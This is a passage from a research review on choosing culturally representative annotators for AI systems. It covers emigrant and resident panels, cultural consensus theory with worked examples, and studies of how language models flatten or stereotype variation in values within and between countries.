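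That is plausible, since someone who has bought dinner in a Shanghai convenience store has less reason to give it a low rating. But knowing both cultures could widen the gap. The annotators also had to place each image on a scale from Chinese to American, which may have encouraged them to answer as they thought was typical of their own group. On average, the Americans rated American images 2.2 points higher than Chinese ones. Neither figure measures how much Americans and Chinese people disagree in general, because the dataset's makers chose many of the items to divide them.

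*NepPlural* is about emigration itself. Its three annotators agreed moderately overall (a kappa of 0.55), but less on the 184 comments in which they found some attitude to migration (0.42). One commenter wrote, "I want to go home but I can't". An annotator who has emigrated may read that sentence differently from one whose children have emigrated, and requiring annotators to be native speakers does not control which of them labels it.

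None of these four datasets was designed to compare emigrants with residents on the same items. A useful test would give the same texts to residents who plan to leave, other residents, recent emigrants and long-settled emigrants. Differences between the two resident groups would indicate selection, and researchers could follow the people who left to see how their judgments changed. They would also need to compare two separate panels of ordinary residents, because a small diaspora panel would differ from a resident one fairly often by chance, even if emigrating had no effect.

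### Residents who resemble outsiders

Requiring residence doesn't guarantee typical judgments either. In *Foreign locals*, Caprar (2011) used interviews and focus groups to study Romanians who worked for American multinationals in Romania. They were not always culturally representative of other Romanians, though researchers and managers often assume that such employees are. Some reflected the national culture more than others, depending on their attitude to it and on the culture of the company. The study doesn't estimate how common each type of employee was.

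Selection and change can therefore happen without anyone emigrating. People who apply to an American company may already differ from their neighbours, and working there may change them further. The same could be true of people who join an English-language annotation platform. Many of the people who told Gallup they wanted to emigrate are presumably still in their home countries, and the younger and better-educated among them are also the easiest for such platforms to reach.

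Comparing emigrant annotators with resident annotators can mislead, because the residents who join a platform may not be typical of their country. In the invented example, emigrants rated divorce at 6.5 and the country's residents averaged 5.5. If the residents who joined a platform averaged 6.2, the two groups of annotators would differ by only 0.3. A developer might conclude that emigrants are a good substitute for residents, even though both groups of annotators are more permissive than the country's residents as a whole.

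### Reasons to include emigrants

Emigrants may be able to say things that residents can't. An annotator in an authoritarian state who labels a joke about the president "not offensive" has to consider who will see the label. Dissenters may also have left the country. Mormons from Denmark and Norway and members of Sweden's free churches were among the first Scandinavians to emigrate, and some were fleeing persecution. A panel of people still living in Sweden would have under-represented the Swedes who objected most to its religious life.

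On a subject that residents can't discuss safely, a resident panel may agree almost unanimously out of fear, and a few emigrants could at least reveal that another view exists. A panel of exiles has the opposite bias, since many of them left because they objected, and those with family at home may not be entirely free to speak either. These are mainly reasons not to use emigrants alone.

People who know two cultures can also anticipate how readers in each will understand a text. A resident of Jakarta may just mark the line about jasmine as wrong, while an Indonesian in California is more likely to realise that the developer needs an explanation. Such explanations still need checking, because people with ties to two countries seem to have overestimated the role of culture when Bui and colleagues asked them about memes.

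Emigrants also use these systems, and the answers affect them. Insults aimed at Pakistanis in Britain hurt people in Bradford, who may hear them every week, but someone in Lahore may not recognise them. When a Bangladeshi family in London asks a chatbot how to plan a wedding, the relevant customs are largely those of Bangladeshis in London, which an annotator in Dhaka may not know. Whether emigrants should also have a say about norms in the country they left is a separate moral question.

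## Are some members of a culture better informants than others?

Some people know their culture's customs and beliefs much better than others do, and researchers can often identify them without knowing the right answers themselves. The method, called cultural consensus theory, works because people who know an answer agree with each other, while people who are guessing often don't. It is well suited to shared knowledge, such as the names of crops or which illnesses people consider contagious, but much less suited to contested values, because it can't distinguish someone who doesn't know the prevailing answer from someone who rejects it.

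### Agreement as evidence of knowledge

Anthropologists needed such a method because they rarely have an answer key. One of them, Boster, led Aguaruna people through gardens in the Peruvian Amazon and asked what kind each manioc plant was. Those who agreed most with other people were also the most likely to give the same answers when he asked again. He concluded that they knew more about manioc, and that women knew more than men.

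Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model with three assumptions:

- every question has one correct answer that applies to the whole group, so there is a single answer key;
- people answer independently, so they agree only because they know the same answers or happen to guess alike;
- each person has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question.

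A person's competence, written *D*, is the chance that they know the answer to a question, from 0 to 1. Someone who doesn't know an answer picks at random from the *L* options. On a test with five options per question, a person with a competence of 0.7 would get 76% right, which is the 70% they know plus a fifth of the other 30%, by guessing.

Now take two people with competences *D*₁ and *D*₂. They both know the answer with probability *D*₁*D*₂, and then they certainly agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they agree with probability 1/*L*. Therefore:

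agreement = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂) ÷ *L*

Rearranging this gives the central result:

*D*₁*D*₂ = (*L* × agreement − 1) ÷ (*L* − 1)

The right-hand side is the pair's agreement corrected for guessing, and it equals the product of their competences. For yes-or-no questions, it is twice the agreement, minus 1. Researchers can calculate it from the answers alone.

One pair isn't enough to find anyone's competence, since a product of 0.56 could come from 0.8 and 0.7 or from 0.56 and 1. Adding a third person solves this. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla answer a long list of yes-or-no questions:

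| Pair | Share of answers that match | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 78% | 0.56 |
| Ana and Carla | 74% | 0.48 |
| Ben and Carla | 71% | 0.42 |

Multiplying Ana's two corrected figures and dividing by the one that leaves her out cancels the other people's competences:

*D*² for Ana = 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64

Ana's competence is therefore 0.8, Ben's is 0.56 ÷ 0.8 = 0.7, and Carla's is 0.48 ÷ 0.8 = 0.6, all calculated without knowing the correct answer to any question.

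With only 40 questions, a corrected agreement of 0.56 has a standard error of about 0.13, so real data from three people would give rough estimates of their competence. Larger groups help because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Romney and colleagues gave 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions to 41 students, which made 820 pairs of students, and chose the competences that best fitted all the pairs together. These estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the students' actual scores.

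### Working out the answers

Once researchers have estimated everyone's competence, they can infer the answer key by giving more weight to people who know more. For yes-or-no questions, the weight that makes the best use of the answers is the logarithm of the odds that the person is right:

weight = ln[(1 + *D*) ÷ (1 − *D*)]

Ana's weight is 2.20, Ben's is 1.73 and Carla's is 1.39. If Ana says yes and the other two say no, their combined weight exceeds hers, and the probability that the answer is no is 72%. A stronger expert could outweigh two weaker informants. An expert with a competence of 0.9 has a weight of 2.94, while two informants with a competence of 0.4 each have a combined weight of 1.69. If both disagreed with the expert, the expert would still be right 78% of the time.

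With all 41 students, the method recovered the correct answer to 39 of the 40 general knowledge questions. It got a question about the film *Spartacus* wrong because most students wrongly believed that its star was called Burton. With only four students, two strong and two weak, it got 37 right. All three mistakes were on questions that split the four students evenly.

As the *Spartacus* question shows, the method cannot distinguish a shared mistake from shared knowledge. For an anthropologist that can be a strength, since a mistaken belief is still part of a culture if nearly everyone shares it.

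### Testing for a single answer key

The calculation would produce an "answer key" even for people who had no beliefs in common, so researchers need to check whether the group shares a single key. They make a table of the corrected agreement between every pair of people. If the group shares a single key, each entry is the product of the two people's competences, and one pattern accounts for nearly the whole table. Factor analysis breaks the table into such patterns, and each pattern's eigenvalue measures how much of the table it explains.

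Aunger (1999) explains in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus* that the usual criteria are a largest eigenvalue at least three times the next, a reasonably high average competence, and no negative competence scores.

Romney and colleagues applied the test to interviews Weller had conducted in a Guatemalan town of 21,000 people. She had asked 24 residents to sort 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, and 23 residents to sort them by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" remedies. The idea of hot and cold remedies goes back to Hippocrates, and many writers had assumed it was a shared belief in Latin America, like beliefs about contagion.

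| | Contagion | Hot and cold remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Informants | 24 | 23 |
| Variance explained by the main pattern | 69% | 23% |
| Variance explained by the next pattern | 8% | 20% |
| Informants with negative scores | 0 | 11 |

The residents clearly shared a set of beliefs about contagion, with an average competence of 0.82. All 24 said that measles was contagious and that arthritis was not. But they didn't share beliefs about which diseases needed hot or cold remedies. Romney and colleagues also checked whether the 12 people with positive scores formed a culture of their own, but their answers didn't fit a single answer key either.

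Seventeen of the 24 said that polio was not contagious, so the inferred answer is almost certainly "not contagious". That answer is useful to a health worker who wants to know what residents believe before a vaccination campaign, but a chatbot should not give it as medical advice.

The method can be overconfident about individual questions. It classified all 27 diseases with a stated confidence above 99.99%, including tonsillitis, which 14 people called contagious and ten did not. If all 24 people had the average competence of 0.82, each would have a 91% chance of answering correctly, and only about one question in 50,000 would get ten or more wrong answers. Tonsillitis was evidently harder or more disputed than the other diseases, which contradicts the method's assumption that all questions are equally difficult. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that breaking this assumption did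 little harm overall, but they advised against relying too much on the answer to any particular question.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a belief is cultural, either. Aunger describes a study by Boster and Weller in which Americans, who have no tradition of classifying foods as hot or cold, sorted them as consistently as a group that has one. The Americans had probably relied on a food's spiciness or serving temperature. Conversely, the Guatemalans must have learned the idea of hot and cold remedies from other people, even though they disagreed about how to apply it. Aunger therefore argues that whether a belief is cultural depends on how people acquired it, not on how many of them hold it.

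### How few informants are enough

If a group does share an answer key, a small number of informants can reveal it. Romney and colleagues calculated how many would be needed for yes-or-no questions:

| Average competence | To settle 95% of questions with 99% confidence | To settle 99% of questions with 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | well over 30 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 16 |
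| 0.8 | 7 | 12 |

Few informants are needed because each one is usually right. At a competence of 0.7, an informant gives the right answer 85% of the time, so each vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by 5.7. A lead of three votes gives odds of about 180 to 1.

The calculation assumes that there is one answer to find, which limits its use to a developer who wants a few well-chosen people to represent a country. Nine informants may be enough to learn whether a town considers measles contagious, but estimating what share of its people approve of divorce takes a much larger panel.

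### When a group has several answer keys

People may disagree because they belong to groups with different beliefs and know their own group's beliefs well. Suppose 15 of 20 informants share one answer key to a set of yes-or-no questions, the other five share another, and the two keys differ on a quarter of the questions. Everyone has a competence of 0.8 in their own key.

These data would pass the usual test, since the largest eigenvalue would be about five times the next and nobody's competence would be negative. The 15 would score about 0.8 on competence and the five about 0.5, so the five would appear to know the culture less well, and nobody might notice that they were an internal minority. The weighting would then reduce their influence to about a seventh of the total, although they make up a quarter of the informants.

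In 2012 Anders and Batchelder extended the model to allow several answer keys in one population. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, then did the same for answers on a sliding scale. The central result gains a third term:

correlation between two people's answers = first person's correlation with their own key × second person's correlation with their own key × correlation between the two keys

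If both people use the same key, the last term is 1 and the formula has the same form as before. If they use different keys, even two very knowledgeable people may agree only weakly. The model estimates both the keys and which key each person uses. Researchers choose the number of keys by fitting the model with one key, then two, then three, and simulating new data from each version. They keep the smallest number that reproduces the pattern of eigenvalues in the real data.

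Anders and colleagues looked for shared answer keys in 66 people's ratings of how important 30 habits were for good health. A single key didn't fit. The best model had three, used by groups of 39, 14 and 13 people. The largest group gave little importance to avoiding genetically modified food or periodically "detoxifying" the body, while both smaller groups considered these much more important. One of the smaller groups opposed animal products and the other favoured them.

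With a single key, the ratings of the 27 people in the smaller groups would have looked like inaccurate reports of the majority's beliefs. But the evidence for a third key was weak, and the three keys had correlations of 0.56 to 0.68 with each other, so the groups agreed on a good deal.

A model with several answer keys also needs enough dissenters who agree with each other. In simulations, Anders and colleagues could recover groups with as few as six members if there were 30 questions. A lone dissenter, or several people who each reject different customs, would still look ignorant. But where dissenters do form groups, a developer has to accept multiple "ground truths", held by people whose consensuses are incompatible (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023, *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*).

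### Reformers and conformists

This difficulty is worse when the questions concern values. The 25-year-old woman in Delhi who sees no reason to wait for her host before eating may know Indian manners very well. Suppose she knows the accepted answers to 20 yes-or-no questions about whether people should follow various customs, but she gives her own views and rejects ten of the customs. Her answers match the key half the time, which gives her a competence of 0. Someone who tossed a coin for each question would get the same score, and the method would give neither of them any weight.

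If she rejected 15 customs, her score would be −0.5, which the model doesn't allow. A neighbour who has never thought about what other people expect but happens to like all 20 customs would score 1.

The same problem arises with real annotators. In CREHate, two annotators from the same country agree on about 70% of posts, or 0.40 after correcting for guessing. If the labels all reflected a single answer key, average competence would be the square root of 0.40, about 0.63. This could mean that a typical annotator knows their country's standard for 63% of posts and guesses the rest, but the same labels could come from annotators who know the standard perfectly well and often disagree with it.

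Researchers have nevertheless applied the method to values. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used it to compare language models with respondents to the World Values Survey, but they warn that a higher score means closer agreement with the majority, not better cultural knowledge. Such a score is more accurately called normativity. Vader (2025) uses this term in *Cultural Normativity Index* for how closely a person's values, beliefs or personality match their society's average. In a study of 8,588 people, she found that normativity was associated with age, parents' education and whether the family home was urban or rural. Giving more weight to annotators with typical values could therefore also give more influence to people of certain ages and classes.

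Asking people the same questions twice, as Boster did with manioc, could separate some dissenters from people who are guessing. The woman in Delhi would repeat nearly all her answers, while someone tossing a coin would repeat about half. But people who are firmly mistaken also repeat their answers. A student who was sure that Burton played Spartacus would probably say so again a month later.

### Asking about the norm instead

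Defenders of the method can reply that these examples misuse it. Romney and colleagues designed it for shared beliefs and wrote that "preference" data would require other kinds of models. They can argue that researchers should ask the woman in Delhi what most people around her consider appropriate. She can then give the accepted answer to all 20 questions and score 1. Her dissent may make her a better informant, since years of scolding have taught her exactly where the rule applies.

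This is a strong reply, and it would make cultural consensus theory useful for finding perceived norms. But it holds only if people can report a norm without confusing it with their own view.

People can at least sometimes distinguish their society's norms from their own views. In the study by Borah and colleagues, most Brazilians said that accepting a late coffee was appropriate, though most would have refused it themselves. The American raters studied by Meaney and colleagues also distinguished general offensiveness from personal hurt, though their two ratings overlapped. Some of that overlap is legitimate, because people often share their society's norms.

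People also tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, according to a review of social psychology research that Aunger cites. One reason is that they spend most of their time with like-minded people and generalise from them. Suppose the woman in Delhi wrongly assumes that most people now agree with her on four of the ten customs she rejects. She would match the key on 16 of 20 questions, and her competence would fall from 1 to 0.6.

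She would deserve part of that penalty, because she would be wrong about her neighbours. But someone with typical opinions can make the same mistake of assuming that everyone else shares them without being penalised, because they will still describe the norm correctly. So even when researchers ask only about norms, the method may favour people with conventional views over people who understand their society better.

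Researchers could measure this bias by asking each person for both their own view and the norm they perceive. If people who misreport the norm usually err toward their own view, the two questions are partly measuring the same thing. If they err equally often in both directions, they are probably unsure what the norm is.

Agreement about a norm can also come from a shared stereotype, which violates the assumption that people answer independently. In the study by Borah and colleagues, agreement was about 80% for people's own country and nearly 90% for distant ones. If the more common answer were always correct, those figures would imply competences of about 0.6 and 0.8, and foreigners would appear to know distant customs better than residents know their own. Small groups may have inflated the figures, but the example shows how easily a shared stereotype can be scored as knowledge under this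 method. A panel of emigrants who all left a country in 2000 could likewise agree closely on norms that residents have since abandoned.

### Competence depends on who else answers

Because the answer key comes from the informants, changing the panel can change both the key and the scores. In the earlier example, 15 people used one key and five used another. If the panel had instead included five people from the larger group and 15 from the smaller one, the scores would have reversed. People who had looked like experts would have scored about 0.5, even though they gave the same answers.

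Aunger found this kind of instability in a study of which foods 450 people avoided. They came from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. When he drew random samples of different sizes from a single ethnic group, the answer keys varied almost as much as the keys for different ethnic groups. People's competence scores also changed with the composition of the sample. He could even construct a sample that failed the test for a shared set of beliefs, though his other analyses indicated that such a set existed.

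He caused some of this instability himself by removing the youngest people from some samples, changing which questions he included, and recoding answers. He acknowledges that this broke the unwritten rules of the method. But samples in AI research vary in similar ways. One annotation platform may have few older users, and another few people without a degree. Developers who calculate competence from whoever signed up are measuring how closely each person agrees with that platform's users, who may have little in common with the rest of the country.

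### Elders, scholars and other recognised experts

A developer could skip the statistics and hire people whom the community already regards as experts. There is evidence that this would help for some kinds of knowledge. In the Mexican town of Pichátaro, the anthropologist Garro found that curers and older women agreed more with each other about diseases than non-curers and younger women did. Romney and colleagues interpret this agreement as a sign of greater knowledge.

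In the Ituri study, by contrast, people whom their community had designated as keepers of traditional knowledge did not score highest on food avoidances, and neither did people with more schooling. Perhaps the designation did not reliably indicate knowledge about food, or the scores did not measure expertise well.

The scores could underrate real experts, who sometimes know that the common answer is wrong. A nurse in the Guatemalan town who knew that polio is contagious would have received a lower competence score for saying so. A religious scholar might likewise reject a practice that most believers think their religion requires. Under cultural consensus theory, people score higher for knowing what everyone else knows, and specialist knowledge is less widely shared.

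Agreement among people with high status has other possible explanations. Aunger reports the anthropologist D'Andrade's suggestion that people who follow cultural standards without question give conventional answers more readily and consistently, which makes them look like experts. D'Andrade also noted that the same people tend to give the most typical answers in word association tests, which have no right answers.

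Who makes the best informant therefore depends on what the developer wants to find out:

| What the developer wants to know | Who is best placed to answer |
|---|---|
| What a religious text or legal code requires | Scholars who have studied it |
| What a specialised craft involves | People who practise it |
| What most members believe or expect | A varied group of ordinary members, perhaps weighted by competence |
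| What members personally think is right | A broad sample, with equal weights |

A rabbi is a better source than a random sample of Jews on whether a particular food is kosher. But a chatbot helping someone plan a dinner for Jewish guests also needs information on how many of them keep kosher and how strictly, and a rabbi may know only the habits of their own congregation.

Nobody can be an expert on an entire culture. Romney and colleagues quote D'Andrade's calculation that to learn ten million pieces of information by age 20, a person would have to learn more than one every waking minute. They expect the best informants to differ by subject, as the women who knew most about manioc might know little about hunting. An elder who settles land disputes may know the rules of inheritance better than anyone else in a village, but that knowledge doesn't qualify the elder to judge which jokes teenagers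 find offensive.

Experts may also have a stake in the answer. Aunger quotes the anthropologist Keesing, who warned that values that seem to have general support can serve some people's interests at the expense of others. Suppose a village's elders, all men, say that daughters don't inherit land. They may be describing the rule accurately, but they may also benefit from it. If a developer interviews only the elders, their answers will probably pass the test for a single answer key, and the data won't show that many of the village's women think the rule is unjust.

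## Do AI models reproduce the disagreement within a country?

AI models mostly don't reproduce the disagreement within a country. They often give the country's most common answer, and when asked for percentages, they can estimate fairly well what share of people give each answer. They are much worse at identifying which questions divide a country. When researchers collect many answers from models to simulate a population, those answers usually vary less than people's do.

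### Three separate tests

A model can give the most common answer, match the shares of people giving each answer, or show which questions are contested, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Suppose 52% of a country's people say yes to one question and 90% say yes to another. Three invented models estimate the two shares:

| Estimated share saying yes | Gives the most common answer? | Matches the shares? | Shows that the first question is more contested? |
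|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | Yes | No | No |
| 75% and 99% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 48% and 88% | Not for the first question | Closely | Yes |

Borah and colleagues ran all three tests on six models, using the same scenarios and questions they had given to 200 people. The models' ranking changed with the test. Qwen, one of the smaller models, often chose the same option as most people when asked what it would do, but it was among the least accurate at matching how often people set the custom aside. A model can do well on the first test by following the custom nearly every time, because most people follow it too.

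The third test measured whether a model's answers varied more across personas on the scenarios that divided people more. The highest correlation was only 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. This may be partly because an average of only about 20 to 30 people judged each scenario, which makes the measure of human disagreement somewhat noisy. The other five models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

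In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to simulate 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, based on each person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. They registered the model's predictions for 22 new questions before the 2026 survey began, so it could not have memorised the results. The simulation ranked the new questions fairly well by average answer (a correlation of 0.71 with the real ranking) but poorly by how much answers varied (0.31).

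Sampling noise explains little of that second result, because two random halves of the human sample produced rankings that correlated at 0.92. Simulated respondents also agreed with each other too much. Their answers had an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for people. Training the model on an earlier wave of the survey raised the correlation for variance to 0.44.

### Who agrees with a model's default answers

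A model that gives one answer to a divisive question will be closer to some people in a country than to others. To find out who those people are, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, from 29 European countries and Israel. They put each question to each model 20 times in English, without naming a country, and kept its most common answer. For each person and question, they then calculated:

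alignment = 1 − (distance between the person's answer and the model's ÷ number of options)

If a person answers 5 and the model answers 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, which has eleven options, the person gets 1 − 3/11, or 0.73, for that question. The person's alignment score is the average over all questions.

Depending on the model, respondents' country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in how well the model matched them. Fifteen social characteristics together, including income, education and religion, explained about as much as country did. Country and social characteristics combined explained 28 to 43%, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

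Richer, better-educated and less religious people tended to match the models better. The gap in match was about 0.04 between people who found it easiest and hardest to live on their household income, about 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims, and 0.09 between Sweden and Bulgaria. Reweighting the samples to give every country a similar social makeup hardly changed the differences between countries. Wightman and colleagues suggest that religious people may score lower because some questions concern gender equality and gay rights, and most models either declined to answer these questions or answered in favour of equal rights.

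These percentages describe variation in how well people match a model, not variation in their values. If a model answers 5, a person who answers 2 and a person who answers 8 both score 0.73, although they disagree strongly. Country explained 7.3% of the variation in fit to Mistral Large and 27.8% of the variation in fit to Claude Opus 4.6, even though both figures come from the same Europeans and the same answers.

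Mistral Large tended to choose the middle of the scale, so its score may partly measure how extreme a person's answers are. Averaging over dozens of questions also tends to raise the country share, as it does in value surveys. For both reasons, the 27.8% is not comparable with the intraclass correlations from value surveys. For most models, country explained relatively less of the variation on the survey's 21 questions about basic values, such as the importance of tradition.

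### Can sixty rows stand for a population?

Asking one model the same question repeatedly doesn't produce the range of answers a population would give. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times to 77% of the questions it answered. Pothugunta and Lalor looked for more variety by combining ten models with six prompt wordings, which gave them 60 rows of answers for each of ten countries.

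They applied cultural consensus theory to these rows and to people's answers from the World Values Survey. They measured how often the models' consensus answer matched the human one, and compared how much of the variation a single shared pattern explained, which indicates how unified a group is. The ranges below cover five ethnically diverse countries and five fairly homogeneous ones.

| Subject | Consensus answers that matched | Variation explained by the main pattern, models minus people |
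|---|---|---|
| Religion | 80–100% | +17 to +18 points |
| Corruption | 80–88% | +12 to +23 points |
| Science and technology | 36–48% | +15 to +20 points |
| Happiness and well-being | 36–44% | −3 to −31 points |

On religion and corruption, the models reproduced the human consensus but overstated its strength. On science and technology, they agreed with each other more than people did, often on a different answer. On well-being, they agreed with each other less than people did. But the paper's example questions on well-being ask about experience, namely whether a family has gone without food, medicine or shelter, so the mismatch is weak evidence about how models handle disagreement over values.

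The sixty rows, which come from ten models given six wordings of a request, are a poor substitute for sixty people. Five of the models are versions of Qwen, two are versions of Llama and two come from OpenAI, so only four developers made all ten. A model's answers to six wordings of the same request aren't six independent opinions. Disagreement among the rows can also come from error, since the smallest models often had the weakest fit.

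Most of the prompts asked how "someone from" the country would answer and required a single number. If 60% of Peruvians would say yes, the best single guess about a Peruvian is yes. Sixty forecasters who knew that figure would all answer yes, and the analysis would show Peruvians as unanimous. Part of the overstated consensus may therefore come from asking for one answer, whether or not the models could have reported the split.

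Models match the overall distribution of people's answers much more closely when asked for percentages than when asked for single answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on World Values Survey questions and measured the gap between the models' distribution and people's, where 0 means identical. The gap was 0.23 to 0.38 when each model had to give one answer per simulated person. It was about 0.04 when the models gave a probability for each option, leaving out one small model whose output was mostly unusable.

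*Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six AI models with World Values Survey respondents. Some demographic groups of only 3 to 42 people came closer to the population's answers than the models did.

Pothugunta and Lalor also hid some dissent by dropping the minus signs that normally mark people who contradict the shared answers. A consistent dissenter therefore scores as high as an equally consistent conformist. They then used these scores as weights when averaging everyone's answers into a consensus.

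Suppose eight people answer three questions on a four-point scale with 4, 4 and 1, while two people answer 1, 1 and 4. All ten get the same weight, so the averages are 3.4, 3.4 and 1.6. These round to 3, 3 and 2, and nobody gave any of those answers. Reversing the sign of every score fits the data equally well, but researchers can choose the version in which most scores are positive, which would keep the two dissenters' scores negative. Few real respondents give exactly opposite answers like these, so the effect on the published results may be small.

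### Prompting by country, language or persona

Developers often try to fit a model to a country by naming the country in the prompt, writing in its language or telling the model to play a citizen. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared these methods on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. GPT-5.4's answers were about 0.34 away from people's answers when it was asked in English with no country named, averaged over 13 combinations of country and language.

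| Prompt, in the local language | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.34 |
| "I am from" the country | 0.34 |
| Answer as if you are from the country | 0.31 |
| How would someone from the country answer? | 0.27 |

Asking for a forecast worked best for three of the four models, but no better than role-play for the fourth. The distance between the models' answers and people's answers could not fall to zero, because the models gave one answer and people in each country gave several. The clearest gains were on religion, while questions about trust in institutions remained difficult. Prompts for Britain, Canada and the United States helped little. Wedgwood and colleagues think the models draw on a "coarse" picture of each culture, which helps when a country differs sharply from the English-speaking default but much less when the differences are subtle.

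Liu and colleagues had more success with changing the prompt's language, perhaps because they asked for percentages. For China, the average similarity between models' and people's answers (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.81 with an English prompt. It rose to 0.84 with either a Chinese prompt or a Chinese persona, and to 0.86 with both. Adding the real Chinese results for five other questions raised it to 0.88. But GPT-5's score rose from 0.83 to 0.90 when it was told in English to answer as a Chinese person, and switching to Chinese then added almost nothing. For newer models, the prompt's language may mostly serve to indicate which country is meant.

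The language of a prompt also can't distinguish between countries that share that language. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with ratings that more than 25,000 people in 90 societies gave to 150 everyday situations. Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, but none of the models reproduced the difference, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

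Naming a country can move a model's answers further from that country's. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, scored eight models on Hofstede's cultural dimensions. Naming the country brought seven of them closer to the intended countries overall. But when told to answer as French people, all eight scored closer to the United States than to France, and on average they were further from France than with no instruction.

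Prompting models with more personal detail doesn't reliably help either. When Borah and colleagues gave models the participants' country, age and gender, two models matched how often people followed custom more closely, one matched it less closely and the others changed little.

### How a nationality becomes a stereotype

Telling a model where a user comes from can produce a stereotype even if the model's information about the country is accurate. The model may commit the ecological fallacy, which is inferring a person's views from the average of their group. Suppose 55% of people in one country approve of divorce and 45% in another. The best single guess is that each person from the first country approves and each person from the second disapproves. If the model guesses this way, a gap of ten percentage points between the countries becomes a gap of 100. Nationality explains 1% of the variation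 in people's views but all of the variation in the guesses.

Chen and colleagues found this kind of exaggeration in nearly every combination of question and group they tested. Among Americans, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. The models also exaggerated the effect of country on most World Values Survey questions. Despite giving identity so much weight, they did not predict individuals well. The best model correctly predicted 28% of people's answers on that survey, while a lookup table of the most common answer among people with similar demographics got 39%. Asking for percentages reduced the exaggeration for some models but hardly changed it for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

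The results of Eriksson and colleagues seem to conflict with this, since the models in their study understated the differences between societies by more than half. The two findings can both be true if models shrink the differences within countries even more. Suppose country accounts for 15% of the variation among people. If a model halves the spread (standard deviation) between countries but cuts the spread within them to a quarter, country accounts for 41% of the variation in its answers, even though the differences between countries have shrunk. The two studies used different questions, so this is only a possible explanation.

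The text that models learn from can also bias them toward outsiders' views of a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* that writers rarely state their own identity, so text that mentions a group may well have been written by an outsider. They compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 Americans, some answering as themselves and others imitating a group they didn't belong to. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the imitations than to the members' own answers. When asked for a visually impaired person's views on immigration, GPT-4 focused on not being able to see the crowds at the border.

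The models also understated the variety of views within groups. In 100 answers per question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of five possible positions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards the most likely text. That explanation is incomplete, because the usual penalty for predicting text is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, so it doesn't favor reducing variety. Later training to give answers that people prefer may be a larger cause, and Wang and colleagues suspect it played a part in the GPT models. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, did not solve the problem, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

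Nationality seems to have a similar effect when people ask for advice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three models ten personal dilemmas, some with the sentence "I am from" followed by a country. The advice was generally more individualist than survey answers from the user's country. For Japan it was more group-oriented than the survey answers, which he attributes to an outdated stereotype. The evidence is suggestive at best, since other models scored the advice and the benchmark for each dilemma was a single survey question.

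In the scenarios from Borah and colleagues, models were more willing to let personal preference override custom in Western and Latin American settings than in South Asian ones. The 25-year-old woman in Delhi who sees no reason to wait for her host may hear that she should wait, while a Londoner with an equally unpopular preference hears that it's up to her. Some of that difference may be accurate, because the country also affected people's own answers. But she asked for advice about her own dinner, and the model can't tell from its estimate of what most Indians would do whether she agrees with them.

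Another approach, proposed in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), is to build simulated respondents from the variation in values that surveys record, instead of relying on what a model associates with a country's name. The correlations between these respondents' answers would still need checking. According to earlier work cited in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), neither personas nor further training reproduced the correlations between answers in the World Values Survey. A simulated country could therefore have the right share of religious people and the right share of people who accept divorce, but the wrong number of religious people who accept divorce.

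## How should annotators be selected, and how many are needed?

The right panel of annotators depends on what a developer wants to learn. Estimating how opinion is divided within a country takes hundreds of people, chosen as randomly as possible. Finding out whether a text offends a small minority takes fewer people, but the developer has to recruit members of that minority deliberately. A random panel of five, a common size in annotation, is too small to be reliable for either purpose.

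Developers often want a "representative" panel, but the word has several meanings, and they call for different people.

### Meanings of "representative"

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller found nine meanings of "representative sample" in common use, according to *Statistics and language*, a chapter of an online statistics book. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) also discuss the political sense of "representative", standing for other people, and advise researchers to use the word sparingly.

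Suppose 10% of a country's people belong to a religious minority, and 80% of them would object to a certain joke, compared with 20% of everyone else. A developer who wants a "representative" panel of 20 could recruit any of these:

| Meaning | Panel of 20 | Expected share who object |
|---|---|---|
| A miniature of the population | 2 minority members and 18 others | 26% |
| Coverage of the population's variety | 10 minority members and 10 others | 50% |
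| Typical people | 20 people from the majority | 20% |
| People authorised to speak for others | Delegates whom religious and civic groups choose | Depends on the delegates |

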